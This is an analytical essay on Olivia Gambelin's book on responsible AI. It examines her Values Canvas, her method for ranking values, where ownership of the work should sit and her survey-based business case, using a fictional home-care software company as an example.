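# Olivia Gambelin on responsible AI strategy and organizational maturity

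## The book and what Gambelin means by responsible AI

Responsible AI is an umbrella term for the business practices that let an organization build or use artificial intelligence well, including governance, risk management, safety and ethics. The name is fairly new. In a 2024 interview, AI Data Analytics Network's *CEO Olivia Gambelin's Interview About Her Journey and Insights in Responsible AI*, the consultant Olivia Gambelin recalled when people in the field had not yet settled on AI ethics, AI governance, trust and safety or trustworthy AI as the name. She said "responsible AI" prevailed once generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text and images on request) made the subject a priority for company boards. Her book *Responsible AI: Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization*, which Kogan Page published in June 2024, is a guide for the business leaders who have to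 organize this work.

Gambelin grew up in Silicon Valley and earned a degree in philosophy and entrepreneurship in 2017, according to Baylor University's *Not 'Can we?,' but 'Should we?'*. She then took a master's in philosophy at Edinburgh, where she concentrated on AI ethics, especially probability and moral responsibility in autonomous cars, according to the citiesabc podcast's biography of her. In 2019 she and a fellow graduate, Anna van Oosterzee, founded a consultancy called Ethical Intelligence. The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy* lists the Scottish Government and the investment firm Franklin Templeton among its early clients. The firm is now a network of practitioners, and Gambelin also consults under her own name. She helps executive teams with strategy and helps product teams design for particular values. Her publisher calls her an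 AI ethicist, while her own website now uses "AI strategist".

### The book and its readers

The book has 272 pages and fourteen chapters, which the contents list on Perlego's *Responsible AI* page divides into three parts. Part One (chapters 1 to 5) covers ethics and values: what they are, how a company finds its own, how they relate to risk and innovation, and why anyone should pay for the work. Part Two (chapters 6 to 9) introduces a planning tool, the Values Canvas, and covers the people who build a company's AI, the process they follow, and the technical measures they take. Part Three (chapters 10 to 14) is about the organization, with chapters on the phases of adoption, building a strategy, who is responsible for it, the job of the responsible AI professional, and putting the strategy into effect.

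Those last five chapters contain most of the book's argument about organizations. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, interviewed Gambelin in December 2024 and said he had read only the first half of the book closely. When he asked who in a company should be responsible for the strategy, she referred him to one of these later chapters, "12 or 13".

In that conversation, published as *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2024), Gambelin called her book "a strategy book for good business in AI". She wrote it mainly for business leaders who feel obliged to do something about AI and are "excited and slightly scared". They kept asking her "where do I start?" and "what am I missing?", and she wanted to be able to hand them the book as the answer. She hoped specialists in the field would find it a well-organized account of what they already knew.

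Gambelin was also clear that she was not writing for companies with bad intentions. Byford asked whether such a company could use her method to build something manipulative, as designers have used their knowledge of users to devise tricks that keep them on a screen, and she agreed that it could. She thinks such products eventually fail because people tire of them, and she regards catching bad actors as the job of regulators and nonprofits. Her method therefore assumes that a company's leaders already want to do well. That is a fair choice for a management book, but nothing in the method would stop a company that only wanted to appear responsible.

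The industry has received the book warmly. Kogan Page's *Responsible AI* page lists a 2025 Independent Press Award for technology, a bronze medal in the Axiom Business Book Awards and another bronze in the 2024 Foreword Indies, although Foreword Reviews' *Responsible AI* page lists it as a finalist. The bookseller Thalia prints ten endorsements on its page for the book, from people at IBM, Salesforce, PwC UK and elsewhere. Geoff Schaefer, the head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, praised the Values Canvas as one of few frameworks that make the subject more practical. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and at least one endorser has a connection to Gambelin. Anik Bose founded the Ethical AI Governance Group, and she sits on its advisory board, according to the author biography on Kogan Page's *Olivia Gambelin* page.

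Ordinary readers were more divided. Eleven people had rated Gambelin's *Responsible AI* (2024) on Goodreads, averaging about 3.5 out of five, but that is too few ratings to prove much. Elizabeth Harrin had expected a book for practitioners and found one for executives. Another reader thought it well organized but "somewhat repetitive and theoretical at times", nearly the opposite of Schaefer's verdict. A third, who was reading for the Foreword awards, felt it sometimes read like a sales pitch for Gambelin's own methodology. On NetGalley, a site where publishers offer advance copies, one reviewer recommended it to people at an early stage but doubted that it suited someone with over twenty years in digital work. Most of these comments fit the audience Gambelin described to Byford.

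The book seems to have received no substantial independent criticism. Publishers Weekly's *The AI Conundrum* (2024) included it in a roundup of titles on AI at work, but its short note described Gambelin's aim without assessing her argument. The sales-pitch complaint therefore deserves some weight, especially as Gambelin is a consultant who sells the method she recommends.

### Responsible AI without ethics

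Gambelin distinguishes responsible AI from AI ethics, and much of her advice depends on the distinction. She sums up responsible AI, the broader category, as good business practice. AI ethics, as she explained to Byford, is one discipline within it, and involves working with specific principles such as transparency, fairness or privacy, or with human values such as empathy and curiosity.

A few months before the book was published, Gambelin distinguished AI ethics from responsible AI slightly differently in an interview with the investment firm William Blair. She described AI ethics as a design practice in which she looks at the technology itself and asks whether it needs to protect or promote a value. Responsible AI had more to do with operations and how a company approaches development. The two accounts are compatible. An ethicist might ask what should count as fair treatment in a lending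 model, while responsible AI determines whether the bank has someone to raise that question, a point in the project for raising it, and a way to act on the answer.

She concludes from this that "You can do responsible AI without ever touching ethics," which may surprise anyone who has read her subtitle. By doing AI well, she means only that a company can get its models into production, its staff use them, and the tools do what it bought them for. A company can fail at all of that without harming anyone outside it. Her examples of such failure are a disrupted team, a tangled workflow, and time and money poured into "a black hole".

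Gambelin counts a failed AI project as a failure of responsible AI even if it harmed no customers. Suppose an insurer buys a system to summarize claims but does not train its claims handlers to use it. They do not trust the summaries and keep reading every file in full, so each claim now takes two steps instead of one. After a year the insurer cancels the contract. No customer has lost a payout or had private data exposed, and an ethicist reviewing the system might find nothing to object to.

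Gambelin told Byford that every company using AI therefore needs responsible AI, while only some will go on to AI ethics. She expects the ones that do to gain a competitive edge in the long run because their products will fit better with how society works, but she gave no figures to support this.

The claim is convincing for cases like the insurer's, but it is harder to accept for everything Gambelin includes in responsible AI. She also includes risk and safety, and in the same answer she described responsible AI as making AI that is not "messing up parts of society and humanity". A company can sort out its workflows without deciding what counts as messing up, but it could hardly run a safety program without doing so, and that decision will be an ethical one whatever the company calls it. The claim is therefore safest when limited to the operational core of the work, which is training, approvals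 and adoption. Gambelin wrote the book for companies that intend to go beyond that core. Its first chapter is about defining ethics in AI, and its second is about finding the company's values.

Byford takes the opposite view, that AI ethics is the whole and responsible AI is a part of it or perhaps only a newer name. He recalled that people in the field first called themselves AI ethicists, and suspected that "responsible AI" caught on because people are sometimes averse to the word ethics. "Always," Gambelin replied. Byford thought this a shame. Gambelin had told William Blair that her split was the commonly accepted one. That may be true in industry, but Byford, who has followed the field for years and sometimes does this kind of consulting himself, did not share her view.

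The disagreement is about more than vocabulary. If ethics is the wider category, a decision to automate part of someone's job is an ethical decision from the start, and a company cannot leave ethics for later. In Gambelin's scheme, by contrast, a company takes up ethics when it is ready.

Her main defense of the scheme is that it works with clients. She told Byford that when a client is stuck on an ethical dilemma, she can set it aside and turn to business practices, where people find it easier to agree. For example, a bank's managers might disagree about what makes a loan model fair but still agree to keep a list of the models in use, name the person who approves each one, and decide who hears complaints. The bank would then have a process for discussing fairness and carrying out whatever it decides.

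Gambelin gave a fuller reason for this order of work in a livestream that the writer Charlene Li excerpted in *Check Your Ethics (To Your Business Outcomes)*. A team that begins with ethics may make excellent decisions about what its AI should do, then find that the company has no protocols for carrying them out. She prefers to set up the structures and policies first, and calls this "slowing down to speed up". This is sensible advice for a company that is making no progress. The risk is that the company never returns to the ethical questions it postponed. A bank with a list of its models and named approvers may feel that it has dealt with fairness, and someone with authority, or an outsider like Gambelin, then has to bring its managers back to the question.

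### People before machines

This preference for structures reflects Gambelin's belief that "9 times out of 10" the challenges companies face with AI are human ones, as she told the podcaster Kimberly Nevala on the Pondering AI episode *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*. She used the same phrase with AI Data Analytics Network. It is a consultant's rule of thumb, which she did not present as a measured statistic. She compares the technology to the tip of an iceberg, with the people who built it, the procedures they followed and their company's values underneath. She argued that understanding those people and procedures does more for the outcome than a fairness metric, a number that shows whether a model treats different groups alike.

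Gambelin described to Nevala teams, large and small, in which everyone says values matter but each person gives a different account of how they apply them. Sometimes a member spends six months looking for a solution, then learns that a colleague has had it for a year. She told William Blair about a healthcare startup that designs software for nurse practitioners but forgets to talk to any. Better engineering would not have solved either problem. Her work since the arrival of generative AI has pushed her further away from a focus on technology. Most of her clients now want to use AI that somebody else built, and she told Byford that how people use a system tends to matter far more than the technology.

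She may push this premise too far. She told Nevala that a team can work with any model architecture and any data set, and that these very rarely decide the ethical outcome, though she allowed for outliers. Yet one of her examples of a fault that companies can no longer excuse is bias in data labeling. She would call that a human failure, since someone should have checked the labels, and she would be right. But almost any technical fault becomes a human failure if one traces it back far enough, which makes the premise hard to disprove and limits its use. A manager with a fixed budget can learn from it to look at staff and procedures early, but not much about how to divide the money between training people and testing models. In practice, Gambelin does not neglect the technical side, since technology is one of the three pillars of her book.

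The same belief shapes Gambelin's view of the role of values in AI. Nevala understood her to be arguing that people should use their values to direct how they develop and use the technology, and Gambelin confirmed this. Nevala contrasted this view with what people often mean by aligning AI with human values, which is building machines that can make moral judgments themselves.

One reason is that designers can build into a machine only as much of a value as they understand. Gambelin's example was curiosity. A recommendation system that suggests random subjects looks curious, but curiosity in a person also involves confidence under uncertainty, an appetite for risk and a desire to know more, which random suggestions don't capture. She would rather ask what kind of system would make its users more curious. This was new research for her next book when she spoke to Nevala, so it extends the argument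 of the 2024 book rather than restating it.

When William Blair's interviewer asked whether a company could blame its AI for a wrongful decision, Gambelin answered that nobody can prosecute an AI system, and that the blame has to fall on a person or a company. If people will answer for what a system does, that is another reason to start with the values they bring to their decisions.

Values still shape the product. A team that cares about privacy has to design for it, and Gambelin gives a chapter to what a company builds into its AI. But she starts with the values of the company itself. She told Nevala that she puts them on the same level as business objectives, because a company builds its mission, its brand and its employees' trust on them.

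## Choosing values and turning them into a strategy

A company that ranks its values alongside its business objectives has to know which values it means, so Gambelin's method starts with the company choosing its values and defining each one. The company also decides whether to use each value mainly to prevent harm or to design better products. It then plans the practical work on a one-page template called the Values Canvas.

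An invented company, Tarnside, can show how these steps connect. It has 200 employees and sells software to agencies that send carers to elderly people's homes. The software uses AI to assign carers to visits and to turn their spoken notes into written records. It affects the carers and the people they look after, as well as the agencies that buy it.

### Choosing the values

The tool for choosing values is the Foundational Value Finder. Ayşegül Güzel, a specialist in AI governance, adapted it from Gambelin's book for civil society organizations (CSOs) in Hive Mind's *The Responsible AI Roadmap for CSOs*, which she updated in July 2026. An organization lists the values it might adopt, then checks whether the law requires or encourages each one (regulation), whether the people around the organization expect it (ecosystem), and whether it is already central to what the organization's own people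 care about (organization). For a CSO, Güzel's examples of the ecosystem are funders, partners and the community.

A value with all three checks is primary, and Güzel treats it as non-negotiable. A value with two checks is secondary, so the organization can turn to it when primary values conflict. A value with one check is tertiary, though it may still matter to the organization.

Güzel credits Gambelin's book with the search for values that all three sources support, and built a workshop around it. Groups first discuss their hopes, fears and non-negotiables, which inform the list. If staff keep mentioning authenticity, for example, the group might add a principle such as "Human at the Core". Güzel expects 12 to 20 candidates and advises narrowing them to three to seven primary ones. She added the opening discussion and the target numbers, and she writes "principles" where Gambelin usually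 speaks of values.

Tarnside's managers score five candidates:

| Candidate value | Regulation | Ecosystem | Organization | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes: data protection law | Yes: agencies and families ask about it | Yes: the founders promised it | Primary |
| Fairness | Yes: discrimination law | Yes: carers want a fair share of good shifts | Yes: it is in the staff handbook | Primary |
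| Transparency | Yes: rules on automated decisions | Yes: carers want reasons for their schedules | No | Secondary |
| Continuity of care | No | Yes: families want a familiar face | Yes: several founders were carers | Secondary |
| Curiosity | No | No | Yes: it is a company motto | Tertiary |

The exercise takes an afternoon and gives the managers a reason for each ranking that they can explain to others. But a value needs legal support to become primary, so Tarnside cannot rank continuity of care above secondary, even if families care about it more than anything else on the list.

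Reserving the top rank for values with legal backing is hard to reconcile with what Gambelin told William Blair about the law. She called legal compliance the baseline, the part a company absolutely must do, and said that ethics starts right above it. The ranking gives most weight to that baseline. It also puts human values such as curiosity and empathy at a disadvantage, since few statutes mention them. The ranking works well enough for deciding what to tackle first, but a company that dropped every value below primary would lose much of what Gambelin means by ethics.

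### Writing a definition people can use

Choosing values will not make a company very different from its competitors. On Pondering AI, Nevala suggested that Gambelin could name four or five values from memory and cover 75% to 90% of what any company lists. Gambelin was willing to try, and she expects privacy to be in nearly everyone's top five, so how each company interprets it matters more.

Gambelin's example of a bad definition is "we don't steal your data", which she thinks covers perhaps 5% of the cases a company will meet. It doesn't help an engineer decide how long to keep customer records or whether a supplier may see them. Her quick check is whether you would proudly shout the sentence from a rooftop. If so, it is probably a rallying call rather than a definition. A definition needs enough depth to shape a particular decision, and people should be able to return to it in different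 situations.

She recommends definitions that are "living" and "layered". A layered definition has a root version for the whole company, a more specific version for each business unit, and another for each product, all referring back to the root. She finds this most useful in larger companies, where the same value takes very different forms in operations, sales and engineering.

Tarnside's root definition of privacy might be: "We collect only what a carer needs to know, show it only to people involved in that person's care, and tell the person who has seen it." Under this definition, the sales team would never use real records in a demonstration, and the support team would open a record only when an agency asks for help with it. The dictation product would leave out of the written note anything the next carer doesn't need.

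A company revises a living definition as it runs into cases that the definition handles badly. Suppose a carer dictates a note that mentions the illness of a client's daughter, who lives in the same house. Tarnside wrote its definition with clients in mind, and the daughter is not a client, so the company extends the definition to everyone in the home. Gambelin compares this to how people learn from experience and says philosophers call it moral maturity.

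This also helps with a paralysis she sees in companies. Leaders have seen AI scandals in the news and feel they must get everything right from the start, so they put off starting. They can begin sooner if they expect to revise what they write.

The same flexibility could let a company weaken a definition whenever it becomes expensive. Gambelin's reasons for updating a definition include the feeling that it isn't producing the results the company wants. Tarnside might decide that its privacy definition "needs fine-tuning" because it wants to train a new model on old visit notes. A company could record each change, the case that prompted it and the name of the person who approved it, so that staff could see whether it was learning from its mistakes or excusing them.

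Güzel adds to this step by having each group explain what a principle means for its work, why it matters, where it might come under strain, and what criteria would show that the group is honoring it. One of her examples is "Achieving Educational Goals", a principle of the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Its criteria are that a use of AI has a clear educational goal, a plan to measure the effect, and a way to prevent non-educational use. A product team can compare a proposed feature with those criteria in a few minutes. Gambelin asks for a definition that people can use as a reference point, and criteria like these are a good way to get one.

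### Protecting a value or designing for it

Once Tarnside has defined privacy, it has to decide how to act on it. Gambelin says every value has a risk side and an innovation side, and she used privacy to explain the difference to Byford. On the risk side, which she describes as a protective mindset, a company asks how to protect its users' privacy and works to prevent violations such as data leaks. On the innovation side, which she describes as a creative mindset, it asks how to design for privacy, and perhaps how to give users a new idea of what privacy could mean for them.

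She gave Nevala a fuller example, a banking app whose makers care about human agency, or people's control over their own lives. A team that only wants to protect agency will restrict where customers' information can go and who can see it. If the team instead asks how the app could give customers more control over their finances, it may come up with something new. Gambelin imagined a system of nudges, controlled by customers, that would let them talk to their financial data almost as if it were an adviser.

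A company makes this choice separately for each value. As Byford and Gambelin discussed, the book has a framework for deciding which side of a value deserves more time and money, and a mature company will balance both. Gambelin told William Blair that companies in finance, health and media tend to come to her worried about risk, while those in creative or less regulated fields more often want a competitive edge.

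Tarnside handles health information, so it spends most of its privacy budget on reducing risk, by strictly limiting access and deleting recordings quickly. It treats fairness the same way, checking each month whether some carers keep getting the worst shifts. The company has few violations to prevent in continuity of care, but it could design a scheduler that tries to send each client a carer they already know. No competitor offers that, and families might choose an agency because of it.

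Gambelin encourages companies to start with risk. She compares this to plugging the holes in a leaking water tank before filling it. She warned Nevala that a team interested only in innovation will probably miss a regulation. Once the guardrails are in place, she said, people can create things without constantly wondering whether they should.

Gambelin's advice about the order is sound, but she may be too optimistic about how much wondering it saves, because new products bring new risks. The banking adviser has to read a customer's transactions to be useful, and both thieves and the bank's own marketing department would want that data. Its nudges about savings could also easily become promotions for the bank's products. Gambelin has considered these risks, and her version gives the customer control and keeps the data inside the customer's own system. But a team would have to work out those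 protections for the new feature, because the existing guardrails would not provide them. Tarnside has the same problem with its scheduler. A carer whom clients like could end up with far more visits than their colleagues, so the company would have to consider fairness again.

### Planning the work on the Values Canvas

Gambelin designed the Values Canvas to help a company put these decisions into practice. She modeled it on the Business Model Canvas, a chart that entrepreneurs use to think through nine areas of a new company. The Values Canvas also has nine elements, three under each of the pillars of people, process and technology. The *Values Canvas* page describes each element as a specific need that a company's responsible AI work must meet. A company can use the template to plan a strategy or to document the work it already does.

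The people pillar covers the people who build or use the AI. Gambelin told Nevala that its elements are educate, motivate and communicate. Staff need training in what the company's values mean for their work. They also need a reason to act on that training, such as performance targets that reflect the values, because busy people will ignore a cumbersome framework unless something rewards them for using it. And they need to talk to each other about how they are putting the training into practice.

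Kogan Page's *The Three Pillars of Responsible AI*, an edited extract from the book, describes the other two pillars. Process is about how people build the AI. A company needs workflows, policies and checkpoints that lead staff to consider its values in important decisions, and Gambelin includes AI governance in this pillar. Technology is about what the company builds. Its data and AI practices must fit its values, and its staff need suitable tools and must keep up with new techniques. She applies the same standards to AI that a company buys, since the public will hold the company accountable for a supplier's bad design.

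To fill in the canvas, a company writes down what it already does about each need and looks for gaps. Tarnside might begin with one need from each pillar, using its definition of privacy:

| Pillar and need | What Tarnside already has | Gap | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: educate | A yearly course on data protection | The course never mentions AI | Add an hour on dictated notes, using the case of the client's daughter |
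| Process: a checkpoint | A checklist for releasing new features | The checklist has no question about privacy | Add a step in which the product manager compares each feature with the definition |
| Technology: data practices | A transcription tool from an outside supplier | The supplier keeps recordings indefinitely | Rewrite the contract so that the supplier deletes each recording within a day |

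Two of the three plans make small additions to what Tarnside already had, which fits Gambelin's advice. When Nevala asked which tools work best, Gambelin said it depends on how a company already makes decisions. Smaller companies lean toward training, and larger ones toward a framework run on governance software. If staff are used to making their own decisions, a rigid framework imposed from above will cause friction and then fall out of use. Sometimes a company only needs to add one step to a tool its staff already use.

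One activity can also meet several needs. Gambelin described a quarterly workshop that trains teams in fairness, rewards people who find new ways to reduce bias, and leaves half the time for discussing recent work. This covers all three people elements, which suits a small company with little money. A larger company might run a separate program for each. If half of the canvas is empty, the managers know where to spend the next quarter's budget.

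The canvas is more useful for finding missing work than for judging the work a company already does. A dull yearly course and an excellent one would fill the same box. Tarnside would need other evidence that the training worked, perhaps from comparing a sample of notes from before and after the course to see whether carers had stopped recording things they didn't need. The canvas also won't correct a poor choice of values, because the company chooses its values before filling in the boxes.

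### When the values suit the company

Byford asked Gambelin whether a company could go through the process and still base its strategy on values that are bad for society. She agreed that it could, either by picking the wrong value or by defining a good one badly. But she thought this was "far less likely" in a company that had selected its values deliberately, written definitions and tested them internally and externally. She thought the more serious mistake was to skip the process because "we're good people".

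She is right that the process helps. Nobody can object if Tarnside announces only that it believes in fairness, but if it defines fairness as giving every agency the same quality of service, a carer can point out that the definition ignores how the software shares out weekend shifts.

A definition can pass both internal and external testing without helping carers if nobody asks them about it. Suppose Tarnside tests the definition on its own staff and on ten agencies. The staff approve because they can meet it easily, and the agencies approve because it is about them. The Value Finder has the same weakness. Transparency became a secondary value at Tarnside because carers wanted reasons for their schedules, but it would have been tertiary if the managers had counted only paying customers as their ecosystem.

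Gambelin described a poor choice as values that "weren't strategically the right values" for the company, its market or the society it serves. This treats a poor choice as a mistake that a sensible company would want to correct, which it sometimes is. But Tarnside's definition of fairness could be excellent strategy, since it pleases the people who pay and costs very little. Her reply therefore deals better with honest mistakes than with self-interest, which can influence well-meaning managers as well as the ill-intentioned ones she leaves to regulators.

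Internal testing also requires a company to act on what its staff tell it. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) recounts how Francine, a tech worker, raised an ethical concern about work for a client, as researchers on ethical design tend to assume people should. Her employer contracted the work out. Francine was glad she did not have to help the client, but the company had done nothing about the harms she and her colleagues had described. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the paper connects it to other research on the power barriers tech workers face when they raise such concerns.

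External testing is Gambelin's safeguard against badly chosen values, but she finds that many companies lack the habit. The startup that forgot to talk to nurse practitioners was her example of a problem she sees quite often, and she called it a democratic failing of the enterprise. She also titled an August 2024 Values Canvas case study in her newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, "Seeking Domain Feedback for AI Alignment".

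The reply would be stronger if it specified who does the testing and what a company must do when the testers object. Güzel partly addresses this. She wants frontline staff and, if possible, community members to take part, and she tells facilitators to record dissent as well as agreement. SSHRC's *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a brief from Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities, proposes more formal checks for government departments. They could publish "value scorecards" with their metrics, targets and the known limitations of their systems, and outside auditors could periodically verify the scorecards.

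A company could do the same. Tarnside could publish how its software distributes weekend shifts and pay an auditor to check the figures. The company could still choose a definition of fairness that suits its customers, but the carers could see what they lost under that definition and argue for a better one.

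## Who owns the work and how leaders are persuaded

Someone at Tarnside has to pay for that audit, read the results and change the software if carers are losing out. Gambelin gives this job to whoever already runs the company's AI, and expects every other department to help. To persuade leaders to fund the work, she offers a business case based on survey figures, then a personal reason unrelated to money.

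### The person who runs AI

Byford had worked in companies with project managers and quality assurance (QA) testers but no ethics team, so he asked Gambelin who owns responsible AI work. He wondered whether QA could keep the measures that show whether a team has done things properly. Gambelin said that in such companies the responsible AI strategy usually sits higher up, with the technical head who owns the AI strategy. That could be a chief AI officer, a chief technology officer or a head of data. She thinks it should sit there, because at the level of strategy "AI and responsible AI are synonymous" (Byford and Gambelin).

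The rule follows from her definition. If responsible AI means getting tools into use and making sure they work, a second owner would duplicate the first owner's job. A second owner might also have little power. If Tarnside gave the strategy to a head of ethics with no engineers, that person would have to ask the chief technology officer for every change to the scheduler.

But under the rule, the person whose job is to deploy AI must also judge when the company should hold back. Suppose Tarnside's chief technology officer has promised the board that forty agencies will be using the new scheduler by summer, and her bonus depends on it. In May the monthly check shows that some carers keep getting the worst shifts. She has to decide whether to delay the launch, and she has the most to lose from a delay.

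Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica described this danger in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, which collects the views of twenty experts (RAI means responsible AI). He argued that a good program helps a company spot potential failures but cannot guarantee that the company will act on them, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model". Francine's employer, for example, knew of her concern and did little about it.

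Outside pressure may not make up for this. When Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked companies in 2025 who mainly held them accountable for their use of AI, 87% named someone internal, such as the board, and only 7.5% named regulators. The check on a technical head therefore has to come mostly from colleagues.

Gambelin's own method offers part of a remedy, because she wants performance targets to reflect a company's values. Tarnside could tie some of the bonus of its chief technology officer, who owns the strategy, to how evenly the software shares out weekend shifts. It could also let the operations director stop a release. BCG recommends that a senior executive lead the work with a team drawn from risk, compliance, ethics, legal, technical and business units. Most of the organizations with the most advanced programs already had both an individual and a committee guiding their strategy,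 according to BCG's *Many Large Organizations Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* (2021). But if Tarnside's committee could only advise, the chief technology officer would still make the decision.

In some companies the owner will be the chief executive. Nearly three-quarters of chief executives call themselves their company's key decision maker on AI, according to BCG's AI Radar 2026. But Deloitte's *AI ROI*, a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, found that the chief executive leads the AI agenda in only 10% of organizations. The surveys asked different questions, and chief executives may rate their own role more highly than their colleagues do. Where chief executives lead on AI, Gambelin's rule would give responsible AI plenty of authority, but few people inside the company could overrule them.

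### Work for every department

Gambelin calls responsible AI "change management", the business term for getting a whole organization to work differently. She told Byford that her book describes what people should do in functions including communications, product management, QA and the technical side of the executive team.

Güzel offers a fuller division of labor in *Responsible AI is a Team Sport* (2025). Her six sources include chapters 12 and 13 of Gambelin's book and guidance from the New South Wales government and the US standards agency NIST, so the division is not Gambelin's alone. She directly quotes only one passage, Gambelin's familiar warning against relying on good intentions.

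In Güzel's scheme, executives and the board set the direction, provide the money and are ultimately accountable. Product managers turn principles into requirements early in a project. Responsible AI professionals train people, develop tools and connect departments that would otherwise work separately, but they do not own the work alone. Ordinary employees follow the guidelines and report problems.

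At Tarnside, the chief executive might decide how much revenue the company will give up to share shifts fairly. The product manager would turn that decision into a limit, such as no carer working more than two weekends in a row. A QA tester would check each release against the limit, much as Byford imagined, and the communications manager would make sure the brochure didn't overstate what the software does. The responsible AI professional, probably part-time in a company of 200, would notice if the lawyer and the engineers meant different things by "fair" and get them to talk.

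Gambelin told Nevala on Pondering AI that people in her kind of position burn out at high rates. She did not explain why, but being blamed for unfair schedules without the power to change them could wear a coordinator down. This is an argument for her rule that someone with a budget should own the strategy.

Gambelin thinks small companies can change their habits sooner than large ones because training 20 employees is far easier than training 2,000 or 20,000. But she adds that they may not be able to afford an ethics team, a dedicated ethics role or an experienced consultant.

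Gambelin recommends outside consultants because they are neutral. She told Byford that they do not play corporate politics and are not after a promotion or a bigger team. They have also seen the same problems in many other companies. Gambelin is one of these consultants herself, and her account leaves out their incentives. A consultant wants a renewed contract and a good reference, and both often depend on the executive whose plans are under review. If Tarnside's chief technology officer hires the consultant, she can also decline to hire them again. The board could reduce this problem by hiring the consultant itself and receiving the report directly.

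### The case for paying

Gambelin begins her business case in *1 Reason Why You Shouldn't Invest in Responsible AI* (2024), an edited extract from the book, by telling readers that responsible AI takes around three years to show a business impact, and that a company in need of quick results may want to spend its money elsewhere. Ordinary AI investments pay back in 1.2 to 1.6 years, she argues, but their average return is only 1.3%. Companies with responsible AI practices have 28% fewer failures, which should improve that return. She adds that 52% of "AI-driven companies" had begun investing by 2023, so those that wait will fall behind.

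Her figures come from two surveys. Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'* describes the first, which MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG conducted in spring 2022 with 1,093 respondents at organizations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, across 96 countries. ESI ThoughtLab's *Driving ROI Through AI* (2020) is based on a phone survey of executives at 1,200 companies in March and April 2020. The 28% does not appear in the published summaries of either survey. The closest figure is "nearly 30%", in Mills, Singer and colleagues' *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, BCG's article on the 2022 survey.

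| Gambelin's figure | How she uses it | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Time to see the impact of any responsible AI initiative | Average time to begin seeing benefits (2022) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 years | Average payback on any AI investment | 1.20 years for the most advanced companies, 1.64 for beginners (2020) |
| 1.3% | Average return on AI | The same (2020) |
| 28% | Average cut in failures with responsible AI practices | Nearly 30% fewer failures where companies put scaling responsible AI ahead of scaling AI (2022) |
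| 52% | AI-driven companies investing by 2023 | Respondents whose companies had some responsible AI practices (2022) |

She reports most of these numbers accurately, but several of them cannot carry the argument she builds on them.

The payback figures are old, as ESI ThoughtLab's researchers did their interviews in the first weeks of the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. They also counted simple software for repetitive office tasks as AI. Companies that sell AI products or advice sponsored the research. The report calls its returns "directional, not definitive", partly because 79% of the companies with no return or a negative one had no system for measuring it.

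Newer evidence on payback helps Gambelin's case. Most of the executives in Deloitte's 2025 survey said a typical use of AI took two to four years to produce a satisfactory return, and only 6% reported payback within a year. A satisfactory return is a higher bar than breaking even, so the surveys don't measure exactly the same thing. But if ordinary AI takes that long, three years for responsible AI no longer looks slow.

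Sources differ on what happens in those three years. Stackpole describes them as the average wait before benefits begin. Another article from BCG describes them as the average time needed to make the necessary changes in operations and culture. A finance director would want to know which is true, because a company might see some benefits long before it had finished changing, or only afterward.

### Fewer failures, and what they are worth

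Gambelin asks readers to imagine the return on AI if companies cut their failure rate "by 28 percent". This could mean a relative cut of 28% or a cut of 28 percentage points. If a company runs 100 AI projects and half of them fail, the relative cut prevents 14 of the 50 failures and leaves 36, while a cut of 28 percentage points leaves 22.

The difference would matter a lot to an investor. If each failure loses all its money and the company earns 1.3% overall, each successful project has to return about twice its cost. The overall return then rises to about 30% with 36 failures and about 58% with 22. The survey's wording, "nearly 30% fewer", supports the smaller improvement.

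Even the smaller figure would appeal to a board, but the survey doesn't support it, because its respondents were not counting projects that lost money. Mills, Singer and colleagues count technical glitches, biased decisions and threats to privacy or safety as failures. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected women would be a failure even if it saved its owner a lot of money. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the responsible AI program.

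It is also unclear how many failures there were to prevent. Mills, Singer and colleagues write that nearly a quarter of respondents reported AI failures, while the MIT Sloan Management Review article on the expert panel, from the same research program, puts the share at 70%. A 28% cut in failures matters far more to a company if the higher figure is right.

The figure also comes from a narrower comparison than Gambelin suggests. Steven Mills of BCG told CIO Dive that companies with both a leading responsible AI program and mature AI had 30% fewer system failures than companies with mature AI alone. Only 16% of companies in the survey counted as leaders. Gambelin applies the result to "organizations with responsible AI practices", which could include a company with a short policy and a yearly course.

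These surveys also cannot show that responsible AI caused the improvement. *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022) identified the leaders from respondents' own answers about the scale and scope of their programs, and judged the maturity of a company's AI from one question about how widely it had adopted the technology. A company careful enough to build a strong program may also hire better engineers and test its software more thoroughly, which would reduce failures anyway.

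ESI ThoughtLab's results show how hard it is to separate these influences. Among companies with returns above 5%, 89% had largely or fully introduced AI ethics standards and training, compared with 9% of companies with zero or negative returns. This fits Gambelin's argument, but the successful companies were also far ahead in preparing their data (87% against 11%) and spent about twice the share of their revenue on AI. Ethics training may have helped, or it may be one of many things that rich, well-run companies do.

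The survey could also understate the leaders' advantage. Mills, Singer and colleagues point out that companies without responsible AI may not know when their systems have failed, so they may report too few failures. Researchers could learn more by following similar companies over several years and comparing those that start a responsible AI program with those that don't.

Small companies have even less evidence to rely on. The 2022 survey excluded organizations with revenue below $100 million, and companies in the 2020 survey had average revenue in the billions. Tarnside's managers could reasonably conclude that responsible AI is associated with success in large companies, but they would have to guess what it would do for their own.

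### Falling behind by 2026

Gambelin warned that a company that did not invest would be "far behind more than half of the industry by 2026". She reasoned that the 52% would have had their three years by then. But the survey dates from spring 2022, so by her reasoning the early starters should have pulled ahead by 2025.

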